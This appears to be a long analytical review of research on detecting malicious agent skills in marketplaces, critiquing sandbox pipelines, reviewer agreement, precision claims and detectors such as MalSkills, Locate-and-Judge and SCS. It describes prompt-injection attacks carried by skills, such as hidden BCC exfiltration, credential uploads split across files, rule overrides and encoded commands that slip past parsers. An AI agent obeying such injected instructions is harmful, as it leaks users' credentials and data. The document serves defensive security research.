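One of the confirmed skills is an email tool that instructs the agent to add the attacker's address as a hidden recipient of messages, without asking or telling the user. The harmful instruction is in ordinary English, which Python and Node.js cannot execute, so nothing will happen if a researcher opens the skill in a container with just those programs. The behaviour appears only when an agent with access to an email account reads the instruction and follows it.

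In their appendices, Liu and colleagues describe the containers' operating environment, monitoring tools, fake keys and time limit, but they do not list an agent or name a model that carried out a skill's instructions. They report using GPT-5.2 only to classify SKILL.md files and write test inputs. The 60-second limit would also have been tight for an agent that had to read a skill, plan a task and carry out several steps.

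An agent may still have been running. The paper describes "activating" skills, which could include giving them to an agent. The repository contains the code that ran the skills in Docker, which could settle the question.

For many skills, it makes little difference whether the sandbox ran an agent. If SKILL.md contains a command that downloads and runs a script, a test program can copy the command out and run it without one. But the authors also describe 16 confirmed skills that override the agent's instructions without downloading outside code, and that they say work entirely through the model's tendency to follow instructions. None of the four runtime criteria directly describes that kind of attack. Such a skill could have met one of them if an agent was present, if the skill also contained code that did something suspicious, or if the test program ran commands it found in the text. If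 a reviewer then recognised the malicious instructions by reading them, the label may well be right, but the sandbox didn't observe the attack that the label describes.

Without an agent, the pipeline would also have missed many instruction-only attacks. GPT-5.2 might have flagged the text, but the skill would have gone no further without a suspicious action in the container. The 157 skills would then include too few of these attacks, and a scanner that did well on the set might do worse on a marketplace.

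A sandbox may need to run an agent program even to trigger some attacks that do not depend on the model's decisions. Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) describes commands in Claude Code skills that run as the skill loads, before the model sees it, so the model's resistance to prompt injection offers no protection. A sandbox has to reproduce that loading step to trigger the commands.

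Later tests have come closer to the conditions in which people use skills. Promptfoo, which makes security-testing tools for AI applications, summarises a method that gives skills generated tasks and decoy resources while monitors track tool calls and changes to the environment. A tool call is an agent's request to use something such as a file editor or an email account, so tracking these calls can show when an agent acts on a malicious instruction. However, one model may refuse an instruction that another follows, so a run with no malicious behaviour doesn't show that the instruction was harmless.

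### What the two reviewers agreed on

The two authors who had defined the patterns independently reviewed the 762 skills with runtime indicators. They studied each skill's logs, inspected the code that had matched a pattern, and compared the documentation with the skill's behaviour. They then classified the skill as malicious or benign and rated their confidence as 1 (uncertain), 2 (probable) or 3 (definite). A skill counted as malicious only if both classified it as malicious with a confidence of at least 2.

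This rule is cautious because one doubtful reviewer was enough to keep a skill out, but it still admits skills that both reviewers considered only probably malicious. Users of the dataset may want to treat those differently from skills with definite evidence, for example by checking whether a scanner's errors are concentrated among the probable cases.

The reviewers agreed on 94.5% of skills, and the authors report a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement between two reviewers that corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

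$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each reviewer assigned labels at random but used each label as often as in the real review. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The correction matters most when one label dominates, because two reviewers who each call 95% of skills benign at random would agree on about 90% of them.

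The reviewers reportedly disagreed on nine skills and resolved these cases by looking at further evidence together. This number is hard to reconcile with the reported 94.5% agreement if both refer to the 762 skills. Nine disagreements would mean 98.8% agreement, whereas 94.5% agreement would mean about 42 disagreements. Among the 157 confirmed skills, nine disagreements would mean 94.3% agreement, which is close to the reported figure but not identical.

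An observed agreement of 0.945 and a kappa of 0.89 imply a chance agreement of 50%, which is what two reviewers would get if they used two labels about equally often. But only a fifth of the 762 skills were ultimately judged malicious. The table compares the reported values with values calculated for some possible explanations.

| What the reviewers compared | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Values reported in the paper | 94.5% | 0.89 |
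| Verdicts on 762 skills, with nine disagreements | 98.8% | 0.96 |
| Verdicts on 762 skills, with 42 disagreements | 94.5% | 0.83 |
| Verdicts on 157 confirmed skills, with nine disagreements | 94.3% | About 0 |
| "Probable" or "definite" ratings on the 157, evenly split, with nine disagreements | 94.3% | 0.89 |

The value is near zero despite 94.3% agreement because both reviewers would have called almost every one of those skills malicious, so chance alone would have produced about the same agreement.

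The last row fits best. On that reading, the authors measured agreement on how strong the evidence was for the confirmed skills, and an appendix does connect the kappa of 0.89 with "independent human judgment on all 157 skills". But they never say that they compared ratings, and the percentage still doesn't quite match. If this explanation is right, there is no published figure for how often the reviewers agreed about the 605 skills they rejected, which include the hardest borderline cases.

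Even a high kappa shows only that the reviewers agreed with each other. The two had written the detection patterns together and seen the same logs, so they could easily have made the same mistakes. The paper cites the marketplaces' removal of the reported skills as outside confirmation.

### The 99.6% precision figure

Liu and colleagues measured the pipeline's accuracy on 150 benign and 150 malicious skills using five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts, or folds, and tests on each in turn. They report 99.6% precision and an average of 0.6 false positives per fold.

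Each fold would contain 60 skills, normally 30 of each kind. An average of 0.6 false positives per fold makes three in total. If the pipeline caught all 150 malicious skills, its precision was

$$\frac{150}{150 + 3} = 98.0\%$$

and any missed malicious skill would make it lower. Averaging the precision of the five folds doesn't help, since no distribution of three false positives among them gives more than about 98.2%.

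Combining the average number of false positives in one fold with the malicious skills in all five gives the reported figure, since 150 divided by 150.6 is 99.6%. This may be a slip in the calculation. The figure would be correct if "fold" meant a complete run over all 300 skills, repeated five times, but the authors describe the false positives as fewer than one per 60 skills, which suggests folds of 60. The difference between 98.0% and 99.6% is small, and the way they chose the test skills matters more.

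The malicious half of the test set came from the 157 skills that the pipeline had already confirmed, so the pipeline was bound to do well on them and the test can't reveal attacks that it misses. The benign half came from skills that the first filter had not flagged. If the pipeline ran on those again in its usual order, the filter should stop all of them before the sandbox, leaving no false positives. The three that occurred may have come from GPT-5.2, which can answer differently on a second reading, or the authors may have sent every test skill to the sandbox regardless of the filter's result. It is also unclear what cross-validation adds. Researchers normally use it to train a system on four parts of the data and test it on the fifth, but this pipeline, as described, has fixed rules and nothing to train.

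The test set's most important omission is the benign skills that triggered alerts in the sandbox, such as penetration-testing tools and credential managers, which a detector is most likely to mistake for malware. They had all matched a pattern in the first filter, so none of them could be in the benign half. The reviewers judged only 157 of the 762 alerts that reached them to be malicious, which gives the automated stages a precision of 21%. The reviewers had to remove the other alerts themselves, and the test set has no independent labels to check their verdicts against.

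The paper's claim of a 150-fold improvement over static approaches is misleading for the same reason. The paper compares its 99.6% with a precision of at most 1.1% for Cisco's Skill Scanner, which assumes that the scanner catches every malicious skill. If half the skills in a test set were malicious, a tool that caught them all would have a precision of at least 50%, even if it flagged everything. The 1.1% must therefore come from a collection in which malicious skills are rare, such as the marketplace crawl, so the two figures cannot be compared.

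### Missed attacks and dormant triggers

To estimate what the pipeline missed, two researchers reviewed a random sample of 413 of the 4,130 candidates it had not confirmed and sorted the sample into three groups.

| Group | Share of the sample | Skills in the sample | Scaled to 4,130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained dormant triggers | 93.2% | 385 | About 3,849 |
| Legitimate security tools | 4.9% | 20 | About 202 |
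| Missed attacks | 1.9% | 8 | About 78 |

The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the percentages. The estimate of 78 missed attacks is based on only eight skills, so the true number could plausibly be between about 40 and 155. Using the best estimate of 78, the first filter passed 235 malicious skills to the later stages, which confirmed 157 of them, a recall of 67%. This excludes any malicious skills among the 94,093 that the filter set aside.

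Dormant triggers could greatly change that result. A dormant trigger keeps code inactive until a condition is met, such as a certain date or the program running on a company's production server. If the inactive code is harmful, the skill is malicious even though it did nothing in the sandbox; otherwise it is a false alarm. Counting all the skills in this group as malicious would raise the total from 235 to about 4,080, or 4.2% of the 98,380 skills in the crawl instead of the published 0.16%, and the pipeline's recall would fall to about 4%. Even if only one in ten were malicious, recall would be about 25% (calculated). Of the uncertainties the authors quantify, this one has by far the largest effect.

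Liu and colleagues are inconsistent about what the group contains. In the main text they write of skills with dormant triggers, while in an appendix they call the same 93.2% "dormant malware" and describe delayed payloads and checks for particular machines. Elsewhere they write that the 4,130 include an "unknown number" of dormant threats, which would be odd if they had just estimated that number at nearly 3,850. The groups also overlap, because the appendix includes attacks that depend on several sessions among the dormant skills, but they define missed attacks as ones that needed several sessions.

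The paper's account of the 605 rejected alerts makes the 93.2% figure harder to believe. It says that most of the 605 were benign tools with security-related functions, and that a smaller subset had dormant or incomplete code. That would mean at least 303 benign tools among the 605, all of which belong to the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates. But the sample implies only about 202 benign tools in all 4,130. Sampling error could explain this gap if the majority was narrow. The paper promises a detailed breakdown of the 605 in an appendix, but the appendix it cites does not contain one.

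A larger problem is that the sample has no group for ordinary benign skills. The first filter flagged skills for actions as common as reading an access key from an environment variable, which the authors note may be normal configuration. Harmless matches like this should therefore make up a good part of the 3,525 candidates that did nothing suspicious in the sandbox. The only one of the three groups that could include them is "legitimate security tools", which is much too small.

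The most likely explanation is that the reviewers used "dormant" for any skill with code that matched a pattern but did not run during the test. The label would then cover both real malware and many harmless functions that the test inputs never reached. This would also explain why the authors reported only the 157 confirmed skills to the marketplaces, although they described thousands of others as potential threats. The reviewers' kappa of 0.87 for this sample implies that they disagreed on only about seven of the 413 skills (calculated), but they could have consistently applied a label that was too broad.

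To find out whether the 385 skills are malicious, someone would have to identify each one's trigger and the action it would set off. They could then meet the condition in a sandbox, for example by changing the clock, machine name or user privileges, and run the skill again. Outsiders cannot easily do this because the team does not distribute the candidates. Until someone runs these tests, 157 is best read as the minimum number of malicious skills in the crawl, and researchers who obtain the unconfirmed candidates should not use them as benign examples in a test set.

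## Searching marketplaces with detectors and reviewing the alerts

A sandbox can miss malicious code that never runs during the test. The alternative is to search a marketplace with a detector that examines each skill's files without running them, and then have people review only the skills it flags. The detector can check a very large collection with little compute.

Three research teams searched marketplaces for malicious skills in 2026, each with its own detector. All of them had to account for credential reads and file uploads that can be harmless, and for attacks whose steps may be spread over several files.

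### MalSkills

Wang and colleagues give the example of a skill for troubleshooting remote connections in which each file looks plausible by itself. Its SKILL.md tells the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic files. A configuration file adds the user's cloud credentials to the bundle and sets an upload address, and a script sends the bundle there.

MalSkills, the team's detector, connects such files in three stages. It first lists security-sensitive operations, such as reading a file, running a command or contacting a server. A set of 2,665 rules finds these operations in code, and a language model looks for ones the rules miss, including those described only in prose. The model has to report evidence with line numbers, not give a verdict. If the model keeps finding the same pattern, MalSkills can turn it into a new rule.

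The second stage builds a graph that links each operation to its file and to the data it uses. Program analysis traces variables through the code. The language model fills gaps, for example by recognising that a variable named "token" and the phrase "API key" in the instructions refer to the same secret. In the troubleshooting skill, the graph contains a path from the credentials to the upload.

Finally, MalSkills compares the graph with known attack patterns, and the language model judges the relevant part of the graph. The researchers call this combination of fixed rules and a language model neuro-symbolic reasoning.

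Wang and colleagues tested each component of MalSkills by removing it and running the tool on 100 malicious and 100 benign skills. Without the extraction rules, recall fell from 0.92 to 0.27. Without the model's final judgement, the false-positive rate rose from 0.05 to 0.49. Removing the model's extraction step or the pattern matching changed almost nothing, so performance on these skills depended mainly on the extraction rules and the model's final judgement. They expect the model's extraction to matter more for subtler attacks, since their test set came from attacks that others had already discovered.

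MalSkills flagged 620 of 150,108 skills across seven marketplaces. Two authors independently reviewed each flagged skill, a third settled their disagreements, and they confirmed 400 (65%) as malicious. The paper doesn't report how often the first two agreed. The confirmed share was 91% on ClawHub (230 of 252) but 46% on the other six marketplaces combined (170 of 368). Many of the rejected skills download and run an installer, and Wang and colleagues note that judging these often requires examining the downloaded program.

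They describe 262 of the confirmed skills as previously undisclosed, counting every confirmed skill from ClawHub, SkillsDirectory and Skills.sh. That count may be too high, because they cite the same archive for their ClawHub data that supplied the known attacks in their test set, and they do not mention removing those attacks before the search.

### Locate-and-Judge

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* presents Locate-and-Judge, which uses a small language model to choose passages for a larger one to examine. The method relies on attention, the weights that determine how strongly a language model draws on each piece of its input. The researchers reason that an injected instruction must attract attention for an agent to follow it.

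A parser first splits the skill into passages such as headings, paragraphs, list items and code blocks. The small model, which has half a billion parameters, then processes the whole skill with a request to understand its operational instructions. The request tells the model not to judge whether the skill is malicious. Each token (a word or part of a word) receives an average attention score, and a passage's score is the sum over its tokens:

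$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{i \in s} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} a_{k,i}$$

Here $a_{k,i}$ is the attention from a token after the skill to token $i$ in one attention head (one of several parallel attention calculations within a layer). The $N$ measurements cover every token after the skill and every head in the model's last four layers. Locate-and-Judge sends the five highest-scoring passages to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger model, which estimates the probability that each contains a malicious instruction. Locate-and-Judge flags the skill if any estimate exceeds a threshold.

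The researchers set the threshold high enough to produce no false alarms on their calibration data. On a separate test set of 21 malicious and 120 benign skills, Locate-and-Judge again raised no false alarms but caught only 11 of the malicious ones. The injected passage was among the top five in 18 of the 21, so the larger model's verdict caused most of the misses. For the marketplace search, the researchers switched to the formula above, which takes less computation than the one used in these tests. Searching 134,934 skills cost about $34, compared with about $76 for having DeepSeek read every skill in full.

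Two researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills and sorted them as follows.

| Category | Skills |
|---|---|
| Openly malicious, for example with "stealer" in the title | 49 |
| Hidden malicious, disguised as an ordinary tool | 82 |
| Offensive or dual-use security tools | 80 |
| False alarms | 27 |
| Disputed between the reviewers | 121 |

The paper reports a precision of 83%, which is 131 malicious skills out of the 158 that were either malicious or false alarms. This excludes the security tools and the disputed cases, which make up more than half of the 359 items reviewed. The confirmed malicious skills are 36% of all 359. Readers also can't check how well the reviewers agreed, because the paper prints the symbol for Cohen's kappa instead of its value.

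The 359 also include alerts from the comparison system, in which DeepSeek read each skill in full. Locate-and-Judge flagged 109 of the 131 malicious skills, including 68 of the 82 hidden ones. Only the full-text reading flagged the other 22. In 13 of those, the attacker had put an encoded installation command on a single line, which the parser had not separated from the surrounding text.

### Compiling instructions and code together

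Zhao and colleagues treat a skill's instructions as a program. Their detector, the Supply-Chain Scanner for Agent Skills (SCS), uses a language model to translate each instruction into simple Python-like statements. These statements may call only a fixed set of functions, such as those for reading a file, sending data or installing a package. For example, an instruction to read a private key and upload it becomes one statement that stores the file's contents in a variable and another that sends that variable to an address. Text that describes no such action produces no statement.

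SCS translates long files in batches and keeps a table of variables so that a phrase such as "the downloaded script" in a later batch still refers to the right thing. A conventional parser rejects statements with invented functions or undefined variables and returns them to the model for correction. SCS then combines the statements with an analysis of the skill's Python, JavaScript and shell scripts in a single graph, so it can follow a file from an instruction into the script that uploads it.

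Each variable in the graph carries a trust level $t$, a sensitivity level $s$ and a set $c$ of the operations that produced it. Higher values of $t$ mean less trustworthy data. When two sources contribute to the same value, SCS combines them cautiously:

$$t = \max(t_1,t_2) \qquad s = \max(s_1,s_2) \qquad c = c_1 \cup c_2$$

The result is as untrustworthy as the worse source and as sensitive as the more sensitive one, and it keeps the operations of both.

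Fixed rules then check for dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data reaching a function that sends it over the network. A language model makes a security judgement only about text that seems to override the agent's rules, classifying it as a real instruction or something else, such as a quoted example.

Zhao and colleagues checked the translation on one instruction from each of 400 randomly chosen ClawHub skills. Five language models translated 92.5% to 94.5% of them correctly. Most skills on ClawHub are benign, so this is weak evidence of how well the models translate instructions that an attacker has worded to mislead them.

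SCS flagged 2,473 of 66,157 ClawHub skills. The researchers ran these with an agent in a sandbox, reviewed the combined evidence by hand and confirmed 627 (25%) as malicious. They do not report how many people reviewed each skill or how often reviewers agreed. The two dominant publishers account for 552 of the confirmed skills. Excluding those leaves 75 confirmed out of 1,921 candidates, or about 4% (calculated).

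### Snyk's confirmed set

Snyk's researchers had used the same approach in February 2026. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) describes their scanner, which combines fixed rules with several language models. They confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand but did not have time to review everything the scanner had flagged, so their data may contain more.

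They counted each combination of author and skill identifier once, regardless of how many versions it had. They counted a skill again if an attacker republished it under a new name or account. One publisher had generated more than 40 skills on the same pattern, so the number of distinct attacks could be well below 76. Wang and colleagues instead counted identical copies once in their test set.

| Search | Skills scanned | Flagged | Confirmed malicious | Confirmed share of flagged |
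|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkills | 150,108 | 620 | 400 | 65% |
| Locate-and-Judge and full-text reading | 134,934 | 359 | 131 | 36% |
| SCS | 66,157 | 2,473 | 627 | 25% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 534 with a critical issue | 76 | Review incomplete |

The last column depends on the reviewers' rules as well as the detector. Locate-and-Judge's share would have been 59% if its reviewers had counted offensive security tools as malicious.

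### Why rare attacks produce many false alarms

Malicious skills are so rare that even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. If a share $\pi$ of skills is malicious, and a scanner has recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, its precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Liu and colleagues crawled 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious. A hypothetical scanner with 93.0% recall and a 6.3% false-positive rate would find about 146 of those and wrongly flag about 6,190 of the other 98,223, so only 2.3% of its alerts would be correct. At five minutes per alert, one reviewer would need about 530 hours to check them all.

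Published rates for real scanners give similar results. *SKILLLITE* reports rates for its own detector and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard on the 157 skills and 299 benign ones. Guo and colleagues tested VirusTotal on the 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills of MalSkillBench. *SkillScreen* (2026) gives the false-positive rate of a detector designed for high recall, measured at 99% recall on attack families absent from its training data. The last three columns below are calculated by applying each pair of rates to the crawl.

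| Scanner | Recall | False-positive rate | Malicious skills found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical scanner | 93.0% | 6.3% | 146 | 6,188 | 2.3% |
| SKILLLITE | 73.7% | 4.8% | 116 | 4,715 | 2.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 87.3% | 16.7% | 137 | 16,403 | 0.8% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 34 | 98 | 26% |
| SkillScreen | 99.0% | 22.6% | 155 | 22,198 | 0.7% |

VirusTotal gives reviewers by far the shortest list of alerts, but it misses nearly four in five malicious skills. For half of the hypothetical scanner's alerts to be right, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 6.3% to about 0.15%. A test set with a few hundred benign skills is too small to establish a rate that low. Even with no false alarms, it would take at least about 2,000 benign skills to do so at the 95% confidence level.

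These precision figures are probably too low, because some of the supposed false alarms could be attacks that Liu and colleagues missed.

### Why test results may not carry over

The marketplace searches produced far fewer false alarms than test-set error rates predict. At the 5% false-positive rate measured on its test set, MalSkills would have raised about 7,500 false alarms, but reviewers rejected only 220 of its alerts, about 0.15% of the skills scanned.

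Two other detectors, SCS and *SkillSieve* (Hou and Yang, 2026), also flagged a smaller share of skills on a marketplace than of benign skills in their test sets. *SkillSieve* uses rules that take little compute to choose which skills several language models will examine.

| Detector | Benign skills flagged in the test set | All skills flagged on marketplaces |
|---|---|---|
| MalSkills | 5% | 0.4% |
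| SCS, average over five language models | 24% (calculated) | 3.7% |
| SkillSieve, first layer only | 31.6% | 13.9% |

The choice of benign skills probably explains much of the gap for MalSkills and SCS. Both teams took popular skills from ClawHub, which likely do more than the average skill and so contain more installation steps and network requests. Marketplaces also hold many simple skills without scripts. However, a detector that flags fewer skills may also miss more attacks, and the number of alerts can't show whether it does.

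Hou and Yang trained an optional classifier that reached an F1 of 0.918 on held-out skills. Its average F1 fell to 0.671 on skills by authors absent from the training data, which suggests that it had partly learned to recognise particular publishers. They also set the threshold of SkillSieve's first layer just below the lowest score of any malicious skill in their labelled set, so the layer's perfect recall on that set does not predict its recall on new attacks.

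*MaliciousSkillBench* separates training and test data by source. On sources absent from the training data, a simple word-frequency classifier caught 95.6% of malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of benign ones. One configuration of Cisco's scanner flagged only 1.1% of benign skills but caught only 2.5% of malicious ones. No detector in the comparison combined high recall with few false alarms.

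A detector's results on the same skills can change with the language model it uses. Yang and colleagues ran AI-Infra-Guard on MalWild, the set of 157 skills, with three language models. Its recall was 9.5% with DeepSeek-V4, 47.4% with GPT-5.4 and 72.6% with Qwen3.6. The 87.3% in *SKILLLITE* comes from a fourth model.

MalSkills' results differed just as much between papers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its language model, Wang and colleagues measured 70% recall and a 14% false-positive rate. Zhao and colleagues used the same model on a test set that drew on the same malicious samples, and their results imply 98% recall and a 74% false-positive rate (calculated). Wang and colleagues' search raised 620 alerts, but it would have raised more than 100,000 if MalSkills had flagged 74% of benign skills. The two teams therefore almost certainly ran MalSkills differently. They may have used different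 versions or different rules for reaching a verdict from its findings.

### How a detector shapes its collection

A collection found by one detector contains only attacks that the detector can recognise. If researchers later use the collection as a test set, similar detectors will do well on it. Their scores will measure how closely they agree with the original detector, and may be a poor measure of how well they find attacks that it missed.

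The Locate-and-Judge paper compares three detectors on 65 malicious skills from the reviewed alerts. Locate-and-Judge caught 62, NVIDIA's SkillSpector 13 and Cisco's scanner 10. Locate-and-Judge or the full-text reading had flagged every skill in the test, so the test excluded any malicious skill that only SkillSpector or Cisco's scanner could detect. Those two scanners may well be weaker, but this selection would make them look weaker even if they weren't.

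Snyk's evaluation has the same problem. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report 90% to 100% recall for their most serious alert categories on the 76 confirmed skills. Reviewers had confirmed those skills by reviewing the scanner's own alerts, so high recall was almost guaranteed.

The overlap between Locate-and-Judge and the full-text reading shows how large the effect can be. Of the 131 malicious skills, both methods flagged 59, Locate-and-Judge alone flagged 50, and the full-text reading alone flagged 22. The first two rows below are calculated from these counts.

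| Malicious skills used as the test | Recall of Locate-and-Judge | Recall of full-text reading |
|---|---|---|
| The 109 found by Locate-and-Judge | 100% | 54% |
| The 81 found by full-text reading | 73% | 100% |
| All 131 | 83% | 62% |

Each system scores higher than the other on a test set built from its own findings. Combining their findings is fairer, but the combined set still omits attacks that both miss. Locate-and-Judge examines only the text of SKILL.md, so its collection probably contains few skills whose malicious part is confined to a separate script.

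### Random audits and pooled detectors

The most direct way to estimate what a detector missed is to audit a random sample of the skills it didn't flag, but none of the three marketplace searches reports such an audit. Zhao and colleagues drew 400 random skills, but they checked how well SCS translated one instruction from each, not whether the skills were malicious.

Because malicious skills are rare, an audit has to cover many unflagged skills to estimate how many malicious ones a search missed. If reviewers examined 3,000 of the roughly 134,600 skills that the Locate-and-Judge search left unflagged and found nothing malicious, up to about 0.1% of the unflagged skills could still be malicious at the 95% confidence level. That is about 134 skills, slightly more than the number of malicious skills the search confirmed.

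Reviewers usually find more attacks for the same effort by concentrating on skills that scored just below the detector's threshold. They might check one in ten of those and one in 1,000 of those that scored lower. To estimate the total, they would then count each malicious skill they find as ten in the first group or 1,000 in the second. The estimate is still unstable, because a single discovery in the second group adds 1,000 to it.

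Pooling, in which reviewers examine everything that any of several detectors flags, finds attacks that a single detector would miss. The full-text reading added 22 malicious skills to the 109 from Locate-and-Judge, at the cost of only four more definite false alarms. The overlap between two detectors also gives a rough estimate of the total. If they made their errors independently, the number of malicious skills would be about

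$$\frac{109 \times 81}{59} \approx 150$$

That would leave about 19 that both missed. But both systems used DeepSeek for the final verdict, so they probably miss many of the same skills, which would make the true number higher. A pool benefits most from detectors that work differently, such as a rule-based scanner, a language model and a sandbox, together with user reports.

A pooled collection should record which detectors flagged each skill. Researchers can then test a detector only on attacks that other detectors found. The figures of 73% for Locate-and-Judge and 54% for full-text reading come from this kind of test.

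## Deciding which skills count as malicious

Two reviewers read 359 flagged skills for the Locate-and-Judge search and left 121 in dispute. More evidence could settle some such disputes, for example by showing where a script sends its data. Others depend on what "malicious" means. A password-cracking tool may do exactly what its documentation describes, and reviewers who agree on every fact about it can still label it differently.

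### Harmful behaviour and intent

Liu and colleagues set two conditions for calling a skill malicious. First, it must do at least one of six things:

- steal credentials
- send sensitive data to an outside address
- download and run outside code
- take more privileges than its stated function needs
- inject instructions that bypass safety controls
- contain capabilities that nobody could infer from its description

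Second, the implementation must point to intentional abuse rather than an accidental bug, because honest developers also write skills that download code or have undocumented features.

The researchers infer intent partly from combinations of actions. In MalWild, their set of 157 confirmed malicious skills, 58 both collect credentials and send data to an outside server. They argue that the two actions together indicate an intent that neither indicates alone. But they counted only skills they had already labelled malicious, so the count can't show that the combination separates malicious skills from benign ones. Many ordinary skills that log in to an online service do both.

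They also look for concealment. Both reviewers judged that 115 of the 157 skills (73%) had some capability that a reader could not infer from the documentation. The paper argues that benign developers have no reason to hide functionality, but careless developers also write incomplete documentation. Yang and colleagues studied why scanners wrongly block benign skills. Of the 2,790 findings they examined, 345 concerned a mismatch between a skill's description and its behaviour. The mismatch was real in 43% of those, although the researchers considered the skills benign.

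### Openly malicious, hidden and dual-use skills

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, the Locate-and-Judge paper, counts a skill as malicious if its behaviour would harm the user who installs it, that user's environment or the agent's intended operation. It puts offensive security tools in a separate dual-use class unless they attack the user or agent. The definition does not explicitly require intent.

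The malicious class includes both openly malicious skills and hidden ones. The researchers suspect that people published many of the openly malicious skills for testing, but still count them because a harmless-looking skill could tell an agent to download one. Liu and colleagues' definition requires intentional abuse, so it might exclude skills published as tests.

Counting the dual-use offensive tools as correct alerts would raise the detector's reported precision from 83% to 89%. The researchers acknowledge that a stricter or more permissive reviewer would get a different figure, and write that ground truth in this field is "constructed rather than given".

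### Skills that help a user harm others

A skill can do what its user asks and still be dangerous to other people. *HarmfulSkillBench* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues) studies skills that a user could install to commit fraud, break into computers or collect private data about someone. It calls these skills "harmful" and reserves "malicious" for skills that attack their own user.

The researchers combined the usage policies of Anthropic and OpenAI into 21 categories, and they count a skill as harmful if its intended use breaks those policies. Fourteen categories cover prohibited uses such as cyberattacks, fraud and weapons development. The other seven cover fields such as medicine, law and finance, where the policies allow AI assistance if a qualified person reviews the output and the user discloses that AI was involved. A skill in these fields counts as harmful if it gives advice without building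 in either safeguard.

The researchers applied this definition to 98,440 skills from ClawHub and skills.rest. GPT-5.4-Mini, an OpenAI language model, rated each skill three times for every category. The researchers flagged 4,858 skills (4.93%) as harmful because their average score exceeded 0.60 in at least one category. Liu and colleagues crawled almost as many skills, 98,380, but confirmed only 0.16% as malicious. The two rates measure different things in different collections, so the gap doesn't mean that Liu and colleagues missed thousands of attacks.

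The 4.93% figure is also uncertain. The model saw only each skill's name, description and section headings, which may not reveal whether the instructions call for human review. That matters for the 1,683 of the flagged skills (35%) in the professional-advice categories. To check the scores, two people read and labeled 500 skills, agreeing with each other on 93.2% of the skills (Cohen's kappa 0.85). Measured against their labels, the threshold had 74% precision and 92% recall. However, all 500 skills had scored at least 0.50, so the recall figure leaves out any harmful skill the model rated lower.

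One flagged skill calculates the probability that an intensive-care patient will die. The researchers describe it as professionally written and "not malicious in intent", but it lets an agent assess critically ill patients without a clinician's review. Another flagged skill gives step-by-step commands for cracking passwords. The label "harmful" covers both, although a marketplace might reasonably add a warning to the first and remove the second.

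To find out how such skills affect agents, the researchers built a benchmark of 200 skills. They took 138 from the two marketplaces and wrote 62 themselves for categories with too few real examples, including all ten on election interference. They gave six language models a simulated conversation in which the model opens a skill and then receives a request. A judge model scored the replies for harm, with lower scores for safer replies.

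| What the model received | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| A harmful request, without the skill | 0.27 |
| The same harmful request, with the skill | 0.47 |
| The skill and a request to plan its intended use | 0.76 |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison because the request is the same. The last row differs in both the request and the expected answer, but it shows that models often fail to object when the harmful purpose appears only in the skill. They refused 9.75% of those requests on average. The models wrote plans without carrying them out, so the scores measure willingness to help, not the damage an agent would do. GPT-5.4-Mini selected the candidate skills, drafted the harmful requests and judged the replies, and it was also one of the six models tested.

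These results give marketplaces a good reason to look for harmful skills, but putting harmful and malicious skills under one label would make the results of a scanner test hard to interpret. A scanner built to protect the person installing a skill can correctly pass a password-cracking tool that doesn't harm that person.

### The grid of intent and harm

Yang and colleagues needed consistent labels to test six scanners, but found that the definition of "malicious" varied across existing datasets. They therefore classified skills by intent, meaning whether someone designed the skill to compromise its user, and by harm, meaning whether its behaviour can cause damage regardless of intent.

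| Intent | Can cause harm | No harmful behaviour found |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | Malicious |
| Uncertain | Suspicious | Suspicious |
| Legitimate | Risky | Benign |

Harm affects a skill's label only when the developer's intent is legitimate. A skill that tries to steal passwords is labeled malicious even if it fails, while a badly written backup tool that could expose the same passwords is labeled risky. A skill with hidden instructions is labeled suspicious if the reviewer can't tell what they are for.

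With this grid, reviewers don't have to guess when the evidence is incomplete, but most of the classification depends on intent, which nobody can observe directly. A careful attacker could make a theft look like a programming mistake, and the skill would be labeled "risky". The grid's intent column also covers only harm to the user, so a fraud tool that works as advertised has no obvious place in it.

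### The re-review of MalWild and MalSkillBench

Yang and colleagues applied the grid to two collections of wild samples in which every skill was already labeled malicious: MalWild and the wild part of MalSkillBench, which had 193 distinct skills after they removed duplicates. They report how many skills they confirmed as malicious and how many benign ones they kept for the scanner test. Subtracting both from the total gives the number of suspicious or risky skills.

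| Collection | Skills reviewed | Malicious | Benign | Suspicious or risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalWild | 157 | 95 (61%) | 34 (22%) | 28 (18%) |
| MalSkillBench, wild part | 193 | 148 (77%) | 19 (10%) | 26 (13%) |
| Both | 350 | 243 (69%) | 53 (15%) | 54 (15%) |

If the new labels are right, only 95 of the 98,380 skills in the original crawl were confirmed attacks, a rate of about 0.10% instead of 0.16%. MalWild's precision would be 61%, or 78% if all 28 suspicious and risky skills proved malicious. Liu and colleagues reported 99.6% for their pipeline.

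However, the published evidence for the new labels is thin. The researchers say they verified the wild labels manually using the grid. They don't report how many people judged each skill, how often those people agreed, or whether anyone ran the skills. They obtained MalWild's instructions and accompanying files from its creators, but mention no logs from the original sandbox tests.

Those logs could change a later reviewer's verdict. The original reviewers settled their nine disagreements only after seeing further evidence, such as network recordings of a skill transmitting credentials. A later reviewer with just the files might well have called the same skills suspicious or benign. All 157 skills had also triggered an alert in the sandbox, and rereading the files doesn't invalidate that observation.

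But a runtime alert doesn't establish intent. A connection to an undocumented domain, for example, could lead to an attacker's server or an analytics service the developer forgot to mention. If the sandbox ran without an agent, both teams also had to judge instruction-only attacks by interpreting their text.

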